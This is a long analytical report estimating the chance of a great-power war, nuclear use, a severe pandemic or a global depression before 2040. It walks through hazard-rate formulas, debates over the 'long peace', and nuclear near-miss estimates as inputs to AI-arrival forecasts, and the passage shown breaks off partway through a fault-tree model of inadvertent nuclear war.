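# The chance of a great-power war, nuclear use, severe pandemic or global depression before 2040, and how often such events halted technology

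## What is estimated, and how a yearly rate becomes a chance before 2040

Great-power wars, nuclear attacks, severe pandemics and global depressions are rare, but within a few years they can kill millions of people or reduce incomes across much of the world. Historians, epidemiologists and economists keep records of past cases, and forecasters publish estimates of how likely future ones are. These numbers are useful for predicting when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive, because a disaster on that scale could delay progress by destroying chip factories, scattering research teams or cutting investment.

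AI forecasts usually estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, report that the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power are now in the 2030s. The end of 2039, about 13 years after December 2026, is therefore a reasonable horizon for asking what might delay or prevent AGI.

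Whether a published date already allows for disasters depends on what the forecasters were told to assume, which is often hard to find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Their 1,714 combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. A similar question, about the automation of every occupation, did not include that instruction, and its 774 answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. They mention expected disruption, the order of the questions and differences in how people read them as possible causes. Expected disruption can hardly be the whole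 cause, since respondents would have had to expect science to stop for decades.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had left the same point unclear. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) acknowledges that the group's supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The group now makes all its forecasts conditional on AI going "as fast as is technically feasible". It gives government intervention as an example of what this excludes, but the condition also excludes slowdowns from wars and pandemics.

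A forecast can be conditional on there being no outside shocks, but *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reasonably argues that forecasters who leave such shocks out of their models should say so, and should give the odds of a shock if they are considerable. Its author had rarely seen AI forecasters do this. The AI Futures Project now states its condition but gives no probability that it will hold, so readers who want an unconditional forecast of when AI will arrive have to find that probability elsewhere.

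### Occurrence, halt and derailment

Three quantities are easily mistaken for that missing number: the chance that a disaster occurs, the chance that it halts technological progress, and the chance that it delays AI past some date.

A halt is a period of at least two years in which the world's technological frontier, the best that anyone anywhere can do, stops improving or gets worse. In a slowdown, it keeps improving but at a lower rate. A derailment is an event that delays a technology's arrival past a stated date it would otherwise have met. Suppose a three-year halt begins in 2030. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2034, it arrives in 2037, still before 2040. If it would have arrived in 2038, it arrives in 2041, and the halt has derailed it relative to 2040. A slowdown can also derail a technology, since six years at half speed cause the same three-year delay.

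So either a halt or a derailment can happen without the other. The only firm relation is that disasters cannot derail AI more often than they occur. The chance of derailment is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the share of disasters that would cause enough delay. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gave a depression a 10% chance within 20 years and, if one occurred, even odds of delaying AGI past 2043, for a 5% chance of derailment. Historical counts are direct evidence of how often disasters occur. They are much weaker evidence of the share that would cause enough delay, which has to be estimated from what happened to technology once a disaster had begun.

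### Where the thresholds lie

Every count depends on a definition, and for rare events a small change in the definition can add or remove most of the cases.

A great-power war is direct fighting between the armed forces of two or more great powers, the few states with the most military power in their time, that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. The most recent was the Korean War of 1950–53, in which American and Chinese armies fought, though it counts only if China was already a great power in 1950. The 1969 border fighting between China and the Soviet Union would appear on a list of all deadly clashes, but it is not counted as a great-power war because, by the usual estimates, fewer than 1,000 troops died.

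Nuclear use means any hostile detonation of a nuclear weapon, so tests do not count. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, which counts as two detonations, or as one episode if we count by war. A nuclear catastrophe means nuclear use that kills at least 10 million people, which has never happened.

A severe pandemic is a new epidemic that kills at least as large a share of humanity per year as COVID-19 did, so COVID-19 counts by definition. It is "1918-scale" if it matches the influenza of 1918. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, use a much higher threshold as an illustration, the death of more than 3% of the world's population (COVID-19 killed well under 1%). They find three cases on Wikipedia's list of epidemics, the earliest being the Antonine Plague of the second century.

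A depression is a fall of at least 10% in a country's output or consumption per person, from peak to trough. After 2008, output per person fell by about 25% in Greece and about 5% in the United States, so only Greece had a depression. With a 3% threshold, both countries would have had one. A global depression is a depression in most of the world's large economies at once, and the slump after 2008 did not meet that definition.

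### From a yearly rate to thirteen years

The hazard rate, written r, is the chance per year that an event begins, given that it has not yet begun. If r is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − r. To get through H years the world has to get through each of them in turn, so the chances multiply, to (1 − r)^H. Whatever is left over is the chance of at least one event:

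1 − (1 − r)^H

For the 13 years to the end of 2039 this comes to the following.

| Yearly rate | Average gap between events | Chance of at least one in 13 years | 13 times the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 years | 6% | 6.5% |
| 1% | 100 years | 12% | 13% |
| 2% | 50 years | 23% | 26% |
| 5% | 20 years | 49% | 65% |

At low rates, multiplying the yearly rate by the number of years is nearly as good. As the rate rises, this overstates the chance more, because it counts a period with two events twice. At 8% a year, it would give a chance above 100% over 13 years. If events occur at a constant rate, with an average gap of 100 years, the chance of one in the next 13 years is 12% whether the last was a year ago or 150 years ago.

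The same formula can be run backwards to convert forecasts with different end dates into yearly rates, which can be compared. If someone gives an event a 30% chance over 75 years, the chance that it doesn't happen is 0.7, so the yearly rate is 1 − 0.7^(1/75), or 0.47%. At that rate, the chance over 13 years is 6%.

A disaster can delay an AI milestone only if the disaster comes first. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gives a 60% chance that by January 2030 there will be an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and an 80% chance by January 2035. At a rate of 1% a year, the chance of a disaster before that milestone is 3% for someone who expects it at the end of 2029, three years away, and 12% for someone who doesn't expect it before the end of 2039. The 13-year figures are therefore an upper limit for anyone who expects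 it sooner.

### Estimating a rate from few events or none

All of this assumes that r is known. Usually r is estimated from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in a stated class of past cases, called the reference class. The reference class might be all years since 1500, or all years since the founding of the United Nations. Four events in 200 years give an estimated rate of 2% a year. No events in 200 years would give an estimate of zero, but hardly anyone would accept that something is impossible because it has not happened yet.

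The classic fix is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in T trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2), as though there had been one extra success and one extra failure. Sevilla and Erdil show why this fails for events spread over time. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, treating the decade as one trial gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. Treating it as ten yearly trials, and applying the rule year by year, gives 11/21, or 52%. The results differ only because each choice of trial brings in a different starting assumption about how common earthquakes are.

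The way out is to drop trials and work in continuous time, with an unknown rate λ of events per year. (At the rates in question λ and r are nearly the same number.) The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a prior, a distribution that expresses what one believes about λ before looking at the record. The gamma distribution is convenient here. In its simplest form the prior is proportional to λ^(a−1), where a is called the shape, and a smaller a puts more weight on very low rates.
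2. Update on the record. If events arrive independently at rate λ, the likelihood of k events in T years is proportional to λ^k · e^(−λT). Multiplied by the prior this gives λ^(a+k−1) · e^(−λT), which is again a gamma distribution, with shape a + k.
3. For a given λ, the chance of no event in the next H years is e^(−λH). Averaging this over the updated distribution gives

chance of none in H years = (T / (T + H))^(a + k)

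The formula adds the shape a to k, so a works like a number of imaginary events added to the record. Sevilla and Erdil begin with a = 0, the only choice that gives the same result whatever the unit of time. But with a = 0 and no recorded events, the formula puts the chance of no event at exactly 1. They call this absurd and finally recommend a = 1, which adds one imaginary event. Statisticians in risk assessment often use a = 1/2 instead, a choice named after the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys.

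How much this matters depends almost entirely on k. The next table gives the chance of at least one event in the next 13 years for a hypothetical hazard with a 100-year record.

| Events in 100 years | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| 1 | 13% | 17% | 22% |
| 5 | 46% | 49% | 52% |

The choice of prior changes the estimate by a few percentage points when five events are on record, but about tenfold when there are none. In the second case, we can't tell from the record which prior is right, so an estimate for an event without precedent mostly reflects the prior.

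Setting a = 1 may overestimate the chance in such cases. After T years without an event, it always gives a 50% chance of one in the next T years, so a century without an event implies a 50% chance in the next century. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* makes a similar criticism of the original rule, which gives the event a 50% chance in the first period and so tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events. The paper proposes setting the starting probability from comparable events or common sense. Sevilla and Erdil agree that this is better where such knowledge exists, and warn that their own rule does worst when the record is short and there was good reason to expect a long wait before the event.

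The gamma calculation includes outside knowledge as imaginary years. Suppose comparable events have happened about once in 200 years. Adding one imaginary event and 200 imaginary years to the abstract hazard's 100 years without an event gives a record of 300 years and lowers the chance for the next 13 years from 12% to 4%. The debate is then over whether those other events really are comparable.

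Often nobody knows how far back the sources are complete, so the researcher starts the window at the earliest known case. That case was certain to fall in the window and carries no information about the rate, so Sevilla and Erdil leave it out of k. As an example, they estimate the chance, as of 2022, of another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile within seven and a half years. They first use the three most recent, in 2010, 2014 and 2015. The 2010 earthquake opens a 12-year window, leaving k = 2. The chance of another is 62% with a = 0 and 77% with one imaginary event added. When they start in 1906 instead, with 13 events after the opening one, the chances are 56% and 58%.

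### What breaks the assumptions

Both formulas assume that the rate is constant. If four events occurred in 200 years, all in the first century, then with a = 1/2 the whole record gives a 25% chance of another in the next 13 years, while the second century alone gives 6%. Which is right depends on whether the rate changed between the two centuries, and the count is weak evidence of that. Even at a steady 2% a year, there is a 13% chance that a century passes without an event. People also tend to notice the quiet period first and look for its cause afterwards, which makes the change seem more certain than it is.

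Uncertainty about a yearly rate, even one that never changes, makes the chance over several years lower than the average rate implies. If a forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 2% or zero, the average is 1%, but the chance over 13 years is half of 23%, slightly less than the 12% that a known rate of 1% would give. Over a century the difference is large, 43% against 63%. Converting a long forecast into a short one therefore requires caution, because the single yearly rate that matches this forecaster's chance over a century is too low for the next decade.

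The formulas also assume that events are independent. If one event makes another more likely soon after, events come in clusters, and counting every event overstates how often a new cluster begins. Ten separate events in 200 years imply a rate of 5% a year and a 49% chance of at least one in 13 years. If the ten were five pairs, with the first event in each pair leading to the second, only five clusters began, and the chance of a new one beginning in 13 years is 28%. The risk just after an event, however, is much higher than the average suggests. Disasters of different kinds can also set each other off, so their chances can't be combined as if they were independent.

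Finally, the past events must be the same kind of event as the one being forecast. A narrow reference class resembles the present more closely but contains few or no events, while a wide one contains more events but may mix circumstances that have little in common. Older records also tend to miss smaller cases. If the record contains no events, the choice of starting year alone can decide the result. At a = 1, a record that starts 25 years ago gives a 34% chance for the next 13 years, and one that starts 400 years ago gives 3%. A calendar year may also be the wrong unit. If a hazard depends on how many pairs of states could fight each other, or how many people could catch an infection, then a year with twice as many of them is closer to two years of exposure. The yearly rate will then drift as those numbers change, even if the risk for each pair or person stays the same.

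## Counting wars between great powers

A yearly rate for great-power war has to come from a list of past wars, so it depends on which states the compilers counted as great powers and which clashes they counted as wars.

### Two lists and some doubtful cases

The Correlates of War project, which American political scientists began in the 1960s, covers the years since 1816. It defines an interstate war as fighting between the armed forces of recognised states that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, counting soldiers but not civilians. Most of the studies below use its list of 95 such wars, which ends with the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The project also lists major powers, with the dates each gained and lost that status, and counts China as one from 1950.

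The political scientist Jack Levy went further back. Levy's list, published in 1983, covers 1495 to 1975 and has 119 wars involving at least one great power. Great powers fought on both sides in 64 of them. Levy also classed about ten as "general wars", in which most of the great powers of the day fought, such as the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars.

In the Correlates of War data, ten wars since 1816 have major powers on both sides. They are the Crimean War, three wars over Italian and German unification between 1859 and 1871, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the First World War, two border wars between the Soviet Union and Japan in 1938 and 1939, the Second World War and the Korean War.

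Korea is the most disputed of the ten because China, which was very poor and had just come out of a civil war, may not have been a great power. Levy and the Correlates of War both treat it as one by late 1950. Others don't, and date the last great-power war to 1945. The war was large enough to count. *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel's study of whether war has declined, cites between 544,000 and 718,000 battle deaths. Soviet pilots also secretly fought American ones over Korea, but that air war alone probably killed too few people to count.

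Proxy wars, in which a great power arms one side and leaves the fighting to others, do not count, however many people they kill. So Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did not start a great-power war, although the United States armed Ukraine. Vietnam is harder to classify because Chinese anti-aircraft crews fired on American planes over North Vietnam in the late 1960s. According to Chinese accounts, about 1,100 Chinese died there. Neither list includes this as a war between China and the United States. If it were one, the peace between great powers would be less than 60 years old.

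### Two wars a century

The best-known simple estimate is in *Great power conflict*, a profile by the researcher Stephen Clare for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It puts the average over the past 500 years at about two great-power wars a century, or 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such war was 21% (0.98^77) for the 77 years from 1945 to 2022, and is 19% for the 81 years to the end of 2026. The chance of at least one in the 13 years from 2027 until 2040 is 23%.

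Clare adjusts the 2% for reasons the risk may have changed, and estimates a chance of about one in three over roughly 30 years. Spread evenly, that is 1.3% a year, or 16% before 2040.

Two wars a century is about the frequency of Levy's general wars. All 64 great-power wars on Levy's list average 13 a century, but most were before 1800, and the ten since 1816 average about five a century. So the 2% refers to wars that are rarer and larger than one that just passes 1,000 battle deaths.

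A higher rate of past wars makes the recent peace harder to attribute to luck, so the risk of a smaller great-power war before 2040 is not necessarily well above 23%. If ten wars were scattered at random over the 211 years from 1816 to 2026, there would be a 1.4% chance that all of them fell before the end of 1953. Some of the ten were closely connected, however, and grouping them into six separate outbreaks raises the chance to 8%. This suggests a change, but the evidence comes from only a handful of events.

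At the 2% rate, the treatment of Korea makes a surprisingly large difference. If Korea was the last great-power war, the peace has lasted 73 years, and the chance of that is 23%. If the count starts in 1945 and includes Korea, there has been one war in 81 years, compared with an expected 1.6. The chance of one war or none in that period is 52%, so the low number needs no special explanation.

### Has the risk fallen?

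The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period since 1945 the "long peace" in 1986, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it belongs to a wider decline in violence. The usual explanations are nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy and international institutions. A quiet period may not last, however. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting research, quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858, 56 years before the First World War began, that war was steadily declining and cited almost forty years of peace as unparalleled.

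Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, tested whether war has declined in *Only the Dead* (2019), mostly with Correlates of War data. Braumoeller measured how often states fight as the number of disputes in which both sides used force, divided by the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight each other, with more weight given to neighbours and great powers. Braumoeller then used an algorithm to find years in which this rate changed by more than chance would explain. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1816 apart from the world wars. The rate fell only around the end of the Cold War, to roughly its level in the late 19th century. Braumoeller found no strong trend in how deadly wars are, either in total battle deaths or relative to the populations at war.

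This is good evidence against the idea that states in general stopped fighting after 1945, but much weaker evidence about great powers. Wars between great powers make up only two of the roughly 50 interstate wars per century, or about 4%, so they could have stopped altogether without much effect on Braumoeller's measure.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset used the 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003 to calculate how long a peace would have to last before luck became a poor explanation for it. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars look like what a constant rate would produce. The sizes of the wars fit a power law, in which the chance of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset estimates α at 1.53, which means that extremely large wars are rare but far more likely than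 under a bell curve, and that long runs of small wars are normal.

Clauset calls a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter by size. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could produce such a slowdown, Clauset kept the historical starting dates and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list. In 62% of the simulated histories, five or fewer large wars occurred over a period of at least 64 years.

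Clauset then ran the simulation forward. Large wars would have to keep to their slower postwar pace for about 100 years after 2003 before 95% of the simulated histories had more of them. With no large wars at all, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset gives a range of 100 to 140 years, and adds that the wait might be shorter under a model that includes who fought, where and why.

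The simulation treats all states alike, so the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s counts as a large war just as a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would have. Clauset concludes that if the process behind interstate wars did change after 1945, the change can't have been dramatic. That seems fair for interstate wars as a whole, but the total could easily hide a dramatic fall in the small share fought between great powers.

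Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reach a similar conclusion from a much longer record. Their data cover 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 victims, including civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. A few decades without one are therefore very weak evidence that such conflicts have become rarer. For the period since 1500, where the sources are better, Cirillo and Taleb could not reject a constant rate. Because the early death tolls are often guesswork, they also tested their results by removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, 100,000 times over, and the estimated tail stayed about as fat.

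They harshly criticize anyone who sees a decline in these numbers, but they also say that the data are evidence neither for nor against a structural change. Pinker had already accepted much of the statistical argument. In a passage that Spagat and colleagues quote, he describes the fat tail of war sizes and says that a war with 100 million dead is extremely unlikely, though not "astronomically unlikely".

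### The case for a change around 1950

Statisticians in Oslo found a change in the same 95 wars that Clauset had used. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of battle deaths, including the smaller wars, and looked for the year at which the distribution was most likely to have changed. The best candidate was 1950. Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars since Korea have killed a quarter as many people as those before it. Hjort added in the same article that the date was uncertain and that 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War was also possible. An earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, had pointed to 1965. (PRIO is the Peace Research Institute Oslo.)

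In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Fagan, Knight and colleagues also find a change around 1950, and another around 1910. Both world wars fall between those dates, so the 1950 shift may be partly the end of an exceptionally violent period. Telling whether the world has since become safer than it was before 1910 requires a comparison with the 19th century.

The Correlates of War data are poor for that comparison. Before 1920, the project generally counted a state only if Britain and France had diplomatic missions there. As Spagat and colleagues point out, its list of interstate wars therefore includes none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and omits the Opium Wars. These omissions make the 19th century look more peaceful than it was, which hides any later decline in war.

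They instead used Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths, whether or not the fighters represented recognised states. Up to 1950, about 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, 82 would have been expected between 1951 and 2011, but there were 49, and the chance of so few is below 0.01%. For wars above the median size, with more than 4,178 deaths, about 40 were expected and 28 occurred. The chance of so few is a little over 3%.

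They found no good evidence of a slowdown among the largest quarter of wars, but they explain that this result is weak evidence either way. A test on few events has low statistical power, so it will often miss a real change. Even for wars above the median size, it would detect a 30% fall in the rate less than half the time.

The same problem is worse for great-power wars. If the chance of war is 2% a year, the chance of unbroken peace takes 148 years to fall below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Counted from 1945, that would be in 2093. Until then, a test of this kind can't show whether great-power war has become impossible or the risk is unchanged.

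The deadliest wars, though, show no sign of becoming less frequent. On the Mars list, ten wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths began between 1800 and 1950. At that rate, four more would have begun by 2011, which matches the actual count.

Part of the remaining disagreement is over whether to divide war deaths by world population, as criminologists do with murders. Spagat and colleagues find much stronger evidence of a decline when they do. Clauset objects that this assumes wars grow in proportion to population, which has little evidence behind it, and that after two centuries of population growth almost any series divided this way will seem to fall. Deaths per person are the right measure of how dangerous war is to someone picked at random. But the chance that a great-power war begins before 2040 depends on how often such wars begin, and dividing by population only changes which of them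 count as large.

Conventional wars have probably become less frequent since 1950, but the numbers alone are not enough to show whether wars between great powers have too.

### What the disagreement is worth

Someone who is unsure whether the risk has fallen can assign a probability to each view and update it using the years of peace. Suppose the yearly risk since 1945 has been either 2%, as before, or 0.2%, and both were equally likely at the start. The 0.2% is illustrative, because 81 years is too short a period to measure a rate that low.

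The chance of 81 years of peace is 19% at the higher rate and 85% at the lower one. The peace is therefore 4.4 times as likely if the risk fell, which moves the weights from 50–50 to 19% on the higher rate and 81% on the lower. The chance of a great-power war before 2040 is 23% at the higher rate and 2.6% at the lower, for a weighted average of about 6%.

The next table shows how the result depends on the assumptions, with one changed at a time.

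| What changes | Weight on 2% a year after the update | Chance before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 6% |
| The 2% rate starts with a weight of 20% | 5% | 4% |
| The 2% rate starts with a weight of 80% | 48% | 12% |
| The lower rate is 0.4% | 21% | 9% |
| The lower rate is 1% | 31% | 16% |
| Korea counts, and the risk fell after it | 21% | 7% |
| Korea counts, and any fall came in 1945 | 70% | 17% |

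The last two rows differ only in the assumed date when the risk fell. At 0.2% a year, a war within five years of 1945 would have been very unlikely, so if the Korean War belongs to the new era, it is strong evidence that the risk in that era was higher than 0.2%. The war belongs to the earlier era if it was what led the great powers to avoid fighting each other, as several historians cited by Spagat and colleagues argue. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it already knowing that peace had followed.

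Assuming a higher historical rate lowers the estimated chance of a great-power war before 2040. The ten great-power wars from 1816 to 1953 give a rate of 7% a year. If 7% replaces the 2% and the peace is counted from 1953, the years of peace almost rule out the higher rate, and the chance before 2040 drops to 3%. Nearly all of that 3% comes from the illustrative 0.2% rate.

Reasonable choices give estimates from about 3% to 17%, while the constant 2% rate gives 23%. None of these estimates uses information about the present, such as relations between the United States and China over Taiwan.

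### How large a war could become

The chance that a war becomes very large is usually read off the fitted tail. Clauset's power law applies to the 51 of the 95 wars that had at least 7,061 battle deaths. For a war that has just begun, it gives

chance of at least X battle deaths = (51/95) × (X / 7,061)^(−0.53)

The exponent is α − 1 because the formula adds up the chances of all sizes from X upwards. For X = 16.6 million, the battle deaths of the Second World War, it gives a 0.9% chance that a given war is at least that large. With a new war every 1.91 years, the chance of at least one such war in a century is 37%. Clauset, who averages over many fits to resampled data, gets 43%, equivalent to 7% over 13 years.

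This 7% is higher than the 6% just calculated for a great-power war of any size. The two figures can't both be right, because a war of that size would almost certainly involve great powers. Clauset's figure assumes that nothing has changed since 1823 and that any war can grow to any size, whoever is fighting.

The estimate is also sensitive to the exponent, α, which Clauset gives with a margin of error of 0.07. The formula gives a 55% chance over a century if α is 1.46 and a 23% chance if it is 1.60. The two world wars strongly influence the slope at the upper end, so a different estimate of their deaths would change it.

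The method is even less reliable for wars larger than any on record, because it makes a war only about 31% less likely with each doubling of the death toll. Braumoeller's similar fit gives any new war about a 1 in 200 chance of killing twice as many soldiers as the Second World War, and at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of 8 billion battle deaths, which is more soldiers than exist. The probability must fall faster above some death toll, but no war has been large enough to show where. Curves with thinner tails, such as the lognormal, fit the same wars about equally well and make the most extreme ones much rarer. Cirillo and Taleb address part of the problem by capping deaths at the world's population. With this cap, they estimate that the true average toll of large conflicts is about twice the recorded average, because the worst conflicts are so rare that most are missing from the historical record.

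Another approach is to look only at great-power wars. Of the ten since 1816, just the two world wars killed more than a million soldiers, which suggests a 20% chance that the next one would do the same. This estimate is crude because it rests on two cases, but it excludes wars that weren't between great powers. It is consistent with 80,000 Hours' view that the next great-power war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties. However, none of the ten was between two states with large nuclear arsenals.

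### Why more small wars need not mean a great-power war

The number of armed conflicts has been rising. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, counts every conflict that involves at least one state and kills 25 or more people in battle in a year. It recorded 61 in 2024, the most since 1946, when its data begin. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) put that year's battle deaths at about 129,000.

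Twice as many conflicts need not mean twice the risk of a world war, because some conflicts are less likely than others to grow into one. All but a handful of the 61 were fought within states. Clauset leaves civil wars out of the analysis because they have different causes and fewer of them become very large. The number of conflicts has also risen before while the danger of great-power war fell. Civil wars peaked around 1992, when relations between Washington and Moscow were better than at any time since 1945.

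The number of conflicts in which two great powers have forces close to each other could matter. In February 2018 American aircraft killed many Russian mercenaries who had attacked a base in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. Russia played down the losses and did not retaliate.

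## Estimating nuclear use from a record with no case since 1945

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. If the record starts with those bombings, it contains no further events in about 81 years. The formula for few events then puts the chance of at least one nuclear use before 2040 at

1 − (81/94)^a

This is 7% with a = 1/2 and 14% with a = 1.

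The starting date makes little difference. In 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons, so it might be better to start around 1960, when both superpowers had enough to deter each other. The results are then 9% and 16%. Counting the 1945 bombings as an event, instead of as the start of the record, changes the results more, to 20% and 26%. But those bombings are a poor guide to the present because no country could then retaliate with nuclear weapons.

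Eighty-one years without nuclear use is good evidence against high rates. At a rate of 3.6% a year, the chance of going that long without nuclear use is only 5%. But the chance is 92% at 0.1% a year and 99% at 0.01%, so the record is little help in distinguishing between low rates, which is where the two priors disagree. After the update, the probability that the rate is below 0.1% a year is still 31% with a = 1/2, compared with 8% with a = 1.

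### What near misses add

To learn more from the same 81 years, researchers study the occasions when nuclear use seemed possible. The yearly rate of nuclear use is the number of such occasions per year multiplied by the chance that any one of them ends in nuclear use. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have turned into nuclear war.

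Listing more incidents does not by itself improve the estimate. Spreading the 60 incidents over the 73 years from 1945 to 2018 gives a frequency of 0.82 a year. None ended in nuclear use, so Laplace's rule gives the next incident a 1/62 chance of doing so, and multiplying the two gives 1.3% a year. With only ten incidents, the frequency would be 0.14 a year and the chance per incident 1/12, for a product of 1.1%. Adding incidents raises the frequency but lowers the chance per incident, so the product stays close to one divided by the number of years, which is the average rate that the zero count with a = 1 already gave.

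The list therefore helps only if someone can say how close each incident came. Baum and colleagues do not give a probability of nuclear war, because they think it would take more detailed analysis than one paper can hold. But people with access to secret information did give numbers for two crises.

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy later put the chance of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought it was about 1%. Both figures appear in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford course handout by the engineer Martin Hellman. Kennedy did not say whether the war would be nuclear, but people often repeat his figure as the chance of nuclear war, as Bunn (2026) does in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear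 War*, a set of Harvard lecture slides.

Neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. Soviet troops on the island also had battlefield nuclear weapons, a possibility American officials gave little thought to. Hellman discounts Bundy's 1% estimate for these reasons. But Kennedy lacked the same information, so his higher estimate isn't reliable either.

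The other number comes from the war in Ukraine, where by late September 2022 Ukrainian troops had just retaken much of the Kharkiv region and were moving on Kherson. According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, an account of Bob Woodward's book *War*, American intelligence saw a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson. Bunn also gives 50%, but if a Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

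At about the same time, officials told CNN (2022) that Russian nuclear use had become more likely but was still not probable. That is compatible with a 50% chance of nuclear use after an encirclement. If the chance of an encirclement was one in ten, for example, this scenario would add only 5 percentage points to the overall risk. *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) reports that American officials also disagreed about how to interpret the intelligence.

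India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Bunn calls it the first large-scale air combat between nuclear-armed states and says the missile and drone strikes reached deeper than any in South Asia for 50 years. Bunn gives no probability that the conflict would have turned nuclear. It isn't clear whether the episode should raise or lower an estimate of the risk, because it showed both that two nuclear-armed states will bomb each other's territory and that they can stop within days.

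### Why the numbers do not add up

Taken at face value, the estimates of one in three for Cuba and one in two for Ukraine add up to 0.83 expected nuclear uses in 81 years, or about 1% a year. That gives a 13% chance of nuclear use before 2040, close to the estimate from the zero count with a = 1. If we instead use Bundy's 1% for Cuba and the illustrative 5% for Ukraine, the total is 0.06 expected uses and the chance before 2040 is 1%, less than a tenth of the first estimate.

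The crises with known odds are also an unusual sample. We know Kennedy's estimate because his aide Theodore Sorensen published it in a memoir. Few people write down the odds they gave to a crisis that never felt dangerous, so the remembered crises look worse than average. But some dangers stay secret for decades, as with the nuclear torpedoes, which became widely known only in 2002.

The estimates are also hard to check afterwards. Russia withdrew from Kherson in November 2022 before Ukraine could surround its troops, so the condition for the 50% estimate was never met. Even if it had been, a single outcome would have been weak evidence of whether 50% was right. Kühn's *The Fall Crisis of 2022* tests several theories of why Russia held back, including deterrence and the taboo against nuclear weapons, and concludes that there were several causes. The margin of safety may have been wide if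 several of these causes would each have been enough alone, but it was narrow if all were necessary.

The Cuban missile crisis is ambiguous in the same way. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, a report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, traces the close calls in that crisis to incomplete information, inappropriate actions by subordinates and missteps. On one Soviet submarine, the captain reportedly wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo before others on board calmed him down. This could have been luck, or the crew could have been working as a safeguard.

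### Multiplying along a pathway

Hellman's handout has a simple model of how a crisis over Cuba could lead to nuclear war. Hellman counts three events between 1960 and 2010 that might have started such a crisis, or 6% a year, and multiplies by 1/3 because only one of them did. The number of potential crises cancels out here too, leaving one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. Hellman then assumes that a crisis has a 10–50% chance of leading to nuclear use, which gives 0.2–1% a year, or 3–12% before 2040. Hellman calls this a lower bound because it leaves out crises that don't involve Cuba. But with Bundy's 1% in place of the 10–50%, the chance before 2040 would be 0.3%.

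Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, model a different route to nuclear use, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could produce an accident.

1. **Crises.** A US–Russian crisis begins with a chance of between 0 and 6% a year, most likely 2%, and lasts 13 to 30 days. The 2% is Hellman's figure.
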